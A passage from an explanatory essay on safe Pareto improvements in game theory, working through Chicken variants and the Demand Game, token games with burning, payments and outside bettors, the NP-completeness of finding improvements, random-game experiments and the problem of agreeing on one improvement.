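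| **Only Player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 |

Each payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This halves every difference between payoffs, so each driver's preference between daring and swerving stays the same, whatever it believes about the other driver. If the drivers would have played the random equilibrium, each still dares with probability 1/6, and its average payoff rises from about 2.7 to about 3.8. Neither driver's payoff falls in any row.

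The drivers still crash 5 times in 12 after both dare because the contest, like the Demand Game, needs a bad outcome to keep its original incentives. If they split the 8 points equally instead, daring would give a driver 4 against a darer and 5 against a swerver, while swerving would give 3 and 4. Both would always dare and get 4, and a driver who would have got 5 by default would be worse off.

This makes the agreement vulnerable once both drivers have written "dare", because both would then prefer to abandon it and share the 8 points. Anyone can see that they have broken it, but neither has a reason to complain.

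More directly, the drivers could reveal what they would have done by default and both swerve whenever both would have dared. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements exist whenever some outcome that survives the elimination of dominated actions isn't Pareto-optimal, provided that the players can reveal their defaults credibly. If drivers don't have to prove their defaults, each has an incentive to claim that it would have dared.

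### What burning, transfers and outside bettors add

Chicken with Concede also shows why burning utility can help, even though it destroys value. Without burning or transfers, no safe token game exists for this game. The outcome (1, 5) is already Pareto-optimal, so the new game has to leave it unchanged. Player 1's payoff of 1 lies between its other payoffs, so any rescaling that keeps it fixed would lower either the payoffs above it or those below it. Player 1's payoffs therefore can't change. Player 2's could all move closer to 5, but the drivers can't soften the crash for Player 2 without softening it for Player 1 too.

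Burning removes this obstacle, because Player 1 can burn whatever it gains. Suppose each of Player 2's payoffs v becomes 0.75v + 1.25. After both dare, the drivers mix crashing and swerving so that each averages −5.5, and Player 1 burns 3.5 to get back to −9. After only Player 1 dares, they play (Dare, Concede) with probability 0.6 and (Swerve, Dare) otherwise, which gives averages of 5.2 and 2, and Player 1 burns 0.2. Player 2 gains in every case but one, and Player 1 is exactly as well off as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in any two-player game where no token game works without burning, burning can't make both players strictly better off.

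Transfers are more powerful, because what one player gives up the other receives. A new game is then feasible as long as no result requires a higher total than the original game can produce. Chicken with Concede therefore has several options. Instead of changing each payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5, the drivers could add 1 to it, which also brings the three peaceful totals to 8. A driver who expects to dare alone would prefer adding 1, which gives 6 instead of 5. A driver who fears a crash would prefer 0.5v + 2.5, which gives −2 in a crash instead of −8.

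Transfers can help even if the original game has no dominated actions. Suppose there is no Concede action and Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone, which gives that outcome the highest total payoff, 7. With transfers, the drivers can turn each of Player 1's payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2 and leave Player 2's unchanged. For example, if only Player 2 dares in the token game, then in the real game Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves, and Player 1 pays Player 2 an amount of 4. Their payoffs are then 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5.

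In ordinary Chicken, the drivers' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the crash, so transfers between them achieve nothing. The drivers can still gain by creating a security and selling it to an outside bettor before they play. The security pays only if both write "dare". In that case, they swerve in the real game, which gives each 3, and each then pays the holder of the security 12. Each driver ends up with −9, as in a crash, but nobody crashes, and the holder receives 24.

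A bettor who expects the random equilibrium puts the chance of both drivers daring at 1/36, and so values the security at 2/3. If the bettor pays that much, each driver receives 1/3 whatever happens, and each driver's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3, the most they can average if they share equally. The sale doesn't affect their choice between daring and swerving because it adds the same amount to every outcome. The bettor is taking an ordinary gamble, not getting a safe improvement.

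The scheme works only if the sale itself does not influence play. The drivers must not commit to reckless strategies beforehand to raise the price, and the bettor must not be able to interfere with the game. The drivers also must not infer anything about each other from the price, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest holding the money in escrow until the game is over. Having a bettor also means that someone would object if the drivers tore up their agreement after both had dared, since the bettor would lose 24 points.

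If nobody is willing to put a probability on the crash, two separate pairs of drivers can still swap securities. Each pair then receives whatever the other pair has to give away, and gains whenever the drivers in the other game both write "dare".

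## How often such improvements exist, and how hard they are to find and agree on

A changed utility function can only alter which of the game's existing outcomes the representatives reach. For an improvement to exist, the game must already contain better outcomes, arranged in a pattern that matches the default contest. Whether it does depends mostly on the actions nobody would take by default.

### The existence condition

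To test a game, we first delete strictly dominated actions until none remain. Any outcome of this *reduced game* could be the default. We then match each remaining action with one of the same player's actions in the original game, never using an action twice. This gives every possible default outcome a replacement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld state that when all players can change their utility functions, a safe Pareto improvement exists if and only if, under some matching, every replacement is at least as good for every player as the outcome it replaces, and at least one replacement is better for some player.

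In the Demand Game, the reduced game leaves each country with two of its four actions, to demand the desert with an army or to refrain with an army. Each country can match these two actions with its original four in 12 ways, which makes 144 combinations across the two countries. Only two of these combinations make neither country worse off. One matches every action with itself, which changes nothing. The other is the improvement described earlier, which matches each armed action with the same choice without an army.

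The adopted utility functions don't appear in the condition, because the players can always copy the default payoffs onto the replacements, as in the Demand Game.

If only one player can change its function, the requirements are stricter. The other players' true payoffs must already match those in the default contest, apart from a rescaling and a shift. Those players must also have their own reasons to avoid the actions outside the new contest. The Complicated Temptation Game meets both requirements.

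### Games without dominated actions

If no player has a dominated action, the reduced game is the whole game. A matching then uses every action exactly once, so it only rearranges the outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Asymmetric Chicken, the version in which Player 1 gets 6 for daring alone, is a game of this kind:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

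In a rearrangement, every outcome has to replace some outcome, including the crash. If the crash replaces any other outcome, both drivers are worse off there, so it has to replace itself. Rearranging the outcomes also can't change the sum of Player 1's four payoffs, which is 1, so if Player 1 gains at one outcome, it must lose at another. The same argument works for any finite game.

The exception is a game with one outcome that is best for everyone. The players can then order their representatives to bring it about, without new utility functions. Asymmetric Chicken has no such outcome, because Player 1's best result is (6, 1) and Player 2's is (1, 5).

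Payments generally make the condition easier to meet, because a replacement then only has to raise the players' total payoff. But they don't help utility-function commitments in Asymmetric Chicken, because rearranging the cells doesn't change the sum of their total payoffs. The earlier token game with payments does improve on Asymmetric Chicken, because the drivers can use (Dare, Swerve) for several symbolic results.

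### Searching for a matching

Deleting dominated actions is quick, but finding a suitable matching may not be. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an improvement exists is *NP-complete*, even in two-player games where only one player can change its utility function. A computer can quickly check a proposed matching, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every game, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

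The proof uses *subgraph isomorphism*, a problem known to be hard. The task is to match each point of a small network with a different point of a large one, so that any two linked points have linked matches. If we write 1 for a link and 0 for no link, each network becomes a table of numbers, and a matching works if no number falls when we replace the small network's points with their matches. This is very similar to requiring that no replacement lowers a payoff.

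Oesterheld and Conitzer build a game that contains both networks and has the same structure as the Complicated Temptation Game. The small network forms the default contest, and the large one forms the contest the players would reach if Player 1 gave up its dominant actions. Extra actions ensure that both players match the networks' points in the same way. A fast method for finding safe improvements would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

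The search is still manageable if few actions survive elimination. If the original game has m actions across all players and the reduced game has l, the search takes time at most proportional to mˡ. For a fixed l, that bound grows only polynomially with the size of the original game. The Demand Game has m = 8 and l = 4, and we can check its 144 combinations by hand. But if a game with nine actions per player reduces to one with eight per player, there are about 132 billion combinations.

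A search doesn't have to check every matching, since it can build one up an action at a time and abandon it as soon as some replacement is worse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld used a depth-first search to find the best improvement in acceptable time in games with up to nine actions per player.

Finding one improvement is easier than listing them all. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the number of improvements can grow exponentially with the size of the game. They suspect that the problem becomes even harder when the game is described by a compact formula rather than a full payoff table.

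In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether players can achieve such an improvement by giving up actions, without changing their utility functions, is also NP-complete. Even checking whether giving up a particular set of actions works is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem, though researchers believe it is easier than the NP-complete ones.

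### Why token games are easier to analyse

With an adopted utility function, replacing one action changes a whole row or column of outcomes. In a token game, the players can translate each symbolic result separately into a lottery over real outcomes. Each symbolic move stands for one default action, so the players don't have to search for a matching. They only have to find a rescaling mᵢ and a shift bᵢ for each player.

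If the players can also pay each other, the problem is short enough to write out. Let S be the highest total payoff in the original game. For every outcome of the reduced game, with payoffs vᵢ, the new payoffs must satisfy

mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ ≥ vᵢ for each player i, and Σᵢ (mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ S.

The players then choose mᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ to maximise their combined gain over all these outcomes. This is a *linear program*, which computers can solve in polynomial time. A safe improvement exists if the maximum is above zero. If the solution sets some mᵢ to zero, player i would no longer care about the result of the token game, so the players have to mix in a little of the original payoffs.

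The solution for Asymmetric Chicken is the earlier token game, with m₁ = 0.8 and b₁ = 1.2 for Player 1 and no change for Player 2. No other token game with payments that keeps the original contest gives either player more at any outcome.

The problem is even simpler if the players can also change utility functions in the token game. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider representatives who value each symbolic result exactly as they would value the corresponding default outcome, while the players privately attach a better real outcome to it. The players can then replace each outcome without changing how the representatives play. A strict improvement exists whenever some lottery over real outcomes is better for every player than one of the possible default outcomes, and a computer can check each default in turn.

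Even this device can't secure every gain that players with reliable predictions could agree on. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a game like Chicken in which the possible defaults pay (−5, −5), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and an outcome that nobody would reach by default pays (3, 3). Suppose the representatives end up at (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half. Each player averages 2, so both would gain on average by agreeing on (3, 3). But a safe improvement can't lower the 4 that one player gets in each of these outcomes, and no lottery improves on either outcome for both players, so each player's average stays at 2.

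### How often improvements exist in random games

To compare the devices, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, or 350,000 in total. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and device, they recorded whether a safe improvement existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff, assuming that every outcome of the reduced game was equally likely.

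The tests included agreements on a single outcome or lottery as a baseline. Such an agreement is safe if it is at least as good for both players as every possible default. The tests also included a version of utility-function commitment with duplicated actions. In this version, a representative can have two labels for the same real action and value them differently, so several default outcomes can share one replacement.

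| Device | Games with an improvement | Average gain over all games | Games with an improvement under mixed dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility functions** | 6.4% | 0.042 | 8.5% |
| **Utility functions, duplicated actions** | 7.4% | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| **Utility functions, payments** | 12.1% | 0.053 | 18.1% |
| **Single agreement** | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.0% |
| **Single agreement, payments** | 10.1% | 0.050 | 13.8% |
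| **Token game** | 9.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% |
| **Token game, burning utility** | 10.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% |
| **Token game, payments** | 46.3% | 0.151 | 51.6% |

Utility-function commitments do slightly worse than the baseline, mainly because the baseline allows lotteries. For example, suppose the only possible default gives each player a utility of 0.5, and two other outcomes give (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Neither is better than the default for both players, but an even lottery between them gives each player an expected utility of 0.6.

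Token games with payments offer an improvement far more often than any other method, though their improvements tend to be smaller. The averages in the table count a game without an improvement as zero. Among games with an improvement, the average gain is about 0.65 for utility functions and 0.33 for token games with payments. In about 71% of the games that token games with payments can improve, only one player can gain, so the other has no reason either to refuse the token game or to take part in it.

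The last column of the table makes the stronger assumption that representatives also ignore any action that is worse than a random mixture of other actions, even if no single action dominates it. For example, suppose Top yields 3 against Left and 0 against Right, Middle yields 0 and 3, and Bottom always yields 1. Neither Top nor Middle dominates Bottom, but tossing a coin between them averages 1.5 against either Left or Right. More games have an improvement under this assumption, because the reduced games are smaller.

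In individual games, the stronger assumption can instead remove the room for improvement, because it may leave only one outcome, which is already best for both players. The weaker assumption might also have allowed a worse outcome, and ruling that out would have counted as an improvement.

### What random payoffs leave out

These rates depend heavily on how often random games have dominated actions. In a 3 × 3 game with independent payoffs, the probability that one action dominates another is 1/8. In a 9 × 9 game it is 1/512, because the action has to win nine comparisons instead of three. Larger games have more pairs of actions, but the average number of dominance relations per player still falls from 0.75 to 0.14. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite this decline and computing time as reasons for stopping at 9 × 9. They started at 3 × 3 because any 2 × 2 game with a dominated action reduces to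 a single outcome.

Random payoffs also rarely produce the patterns that utility-function commitments require. One random cell is better than another for both players only one time in four. If a 2 × 2 contest remains, and a given matching replaces its four outcomes with four entirely different cells, all four replacements are better about one time in 256. (The true figure is probably lower, because dominated actions tend to have low payoffs.)

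In the Demand Game, the unarmed contest resembles the armed one because the countries want the same desert whether or not they have armies. Similarly, Alice and Bob had the same disagreement over their contract with or without loopholes. In many real conflicts, the parties may be able to pursue the same dispute by less harmful means, but a party that did so alone would be vulnerable. If so, the 6.4% figure underestimates how often utility-function commitments could help in such conflicts.

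The experiment also makes improvements seem more common than they are because the players' payoffs are independent, so their interests conflict only by chance. In a real dispute over something of fixed value, one side's gain is usually the other's loss. If the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, no device that relies only on the game's own outcomes and payments between the players can make both better off.

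The random sample also has no exact ties, because its payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, and this particularly favours token games with payments. Such token games can still help when a single possible default has the highest total payoff, as in Asymmetric Chicken, but may achieve nothing when several outcomes share the highest total, as in ordinary Chicken. Games about dividing a fixed amount often have ties of this kind.

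Sauerberg and Oesterheld got qualitatively similar results when they drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, but normal payoffs, like uniform ones, lack ties and any relationship between outcomes. To estimate how often improvements exist in real conflicts, someone would have to collect games that model them.

### Agreeing on one improvement

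Players who have several safe improvements available may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem* and illustrate it with an extended Demand Game. Each country gets another unarmed action, DL′, which is the same as demanding the desert with only a leader, except that Country 1 peacefully annexes the desert if both countries choose it. Country 1 wants this outcome to replace war, while Country 2 prefers the original replacement, which gives each country a payoff of 1.

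Suppose that peaceful annexation is worth 2 to Country 1 and 0 to Country 2, and that the commissions would play the random equilibrium, in which war breaks out 1 time in 16. The countries' average payoffs are then:

| Agreement | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Original replacement for war** | 1 | 1 |
| **Peaceful annexation replaces war** | 1.06 | 0.94 |

This dispute is much milder than the one over the desert. Each country would gain about 0.06 by getting its preferred agreement instead of the other one, but would lose at least 0.19 if the countries failed to agree.

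A player may not know which improvement it prefers. To choose between one that mainly softens a war and another that mainly raises the payoffs from peace, the player has to predict how likely war is. Safe improvements were meant to make that kind of prediction unnecessary.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player can benefit without solving this problem. It can tell its representative to accept whichever safe improvement the other player demands, provided no further safe improvement on it exists. In the extended Demand Game, a Country 2 that does this averages at least 0.94 instead of 0.75. If both players did this, they would need a rule for choosing between improvements, but this seems a smaller problem. In a symmetric game, a symmetric improvement is a natural choice.

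The drawback is that an accommodating player can expect the other to demand its own favourite improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much the accommodating player would lose in their random games. They treated each game as a bargaining problem in which the players try to agree on a safe improvement and otherwise play the original game. They calculated what share of its greatest possible gain a player gets if the other's favourite is chosen, and what share it gets under the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two players' gains.

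| Device | Improvable games where both players have the same favourite | Share of best gain kept at the other's favourite | Share of best gain at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility functions** | 97% | 46% | 82% |
| **Utility functions, duplicated actions** | 91% | 75% | 92% |
| **Utility functions, payments** | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| **Single agreement** | 65% | 14% | 67% |
| **Token game** | 54% | 15% | 68% |
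| **Token game, payments** | 11% | 9% | 62% |

(The last two columns cover only games in which both players can gain and their favourites differ.)

Utility-function commitments therefore produce the easiest bargaining problems, as long as the players can't pay each other. One likely reason is that games that allow such improvements usually offer very few, and the players can't fine-tune them. The players' favourite improvements differed in only 759 of the 350,000 games. Token games, by contrast, offer a continuous range of rescalings and shifts. Allowing payments makes bargaining harder with every device, because the players can then disagree about how to divide the gains.

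The analysis assumes that both players know what every improvement is worth to each of them. In practice, that value depends on each player's private beliefs about the default, which a player may have reason to misrepresent. In Chicken with Concede, for example, a driver who fears a crash might try to look confident by demanding the agreement that suits a driver who expects to dare alone.
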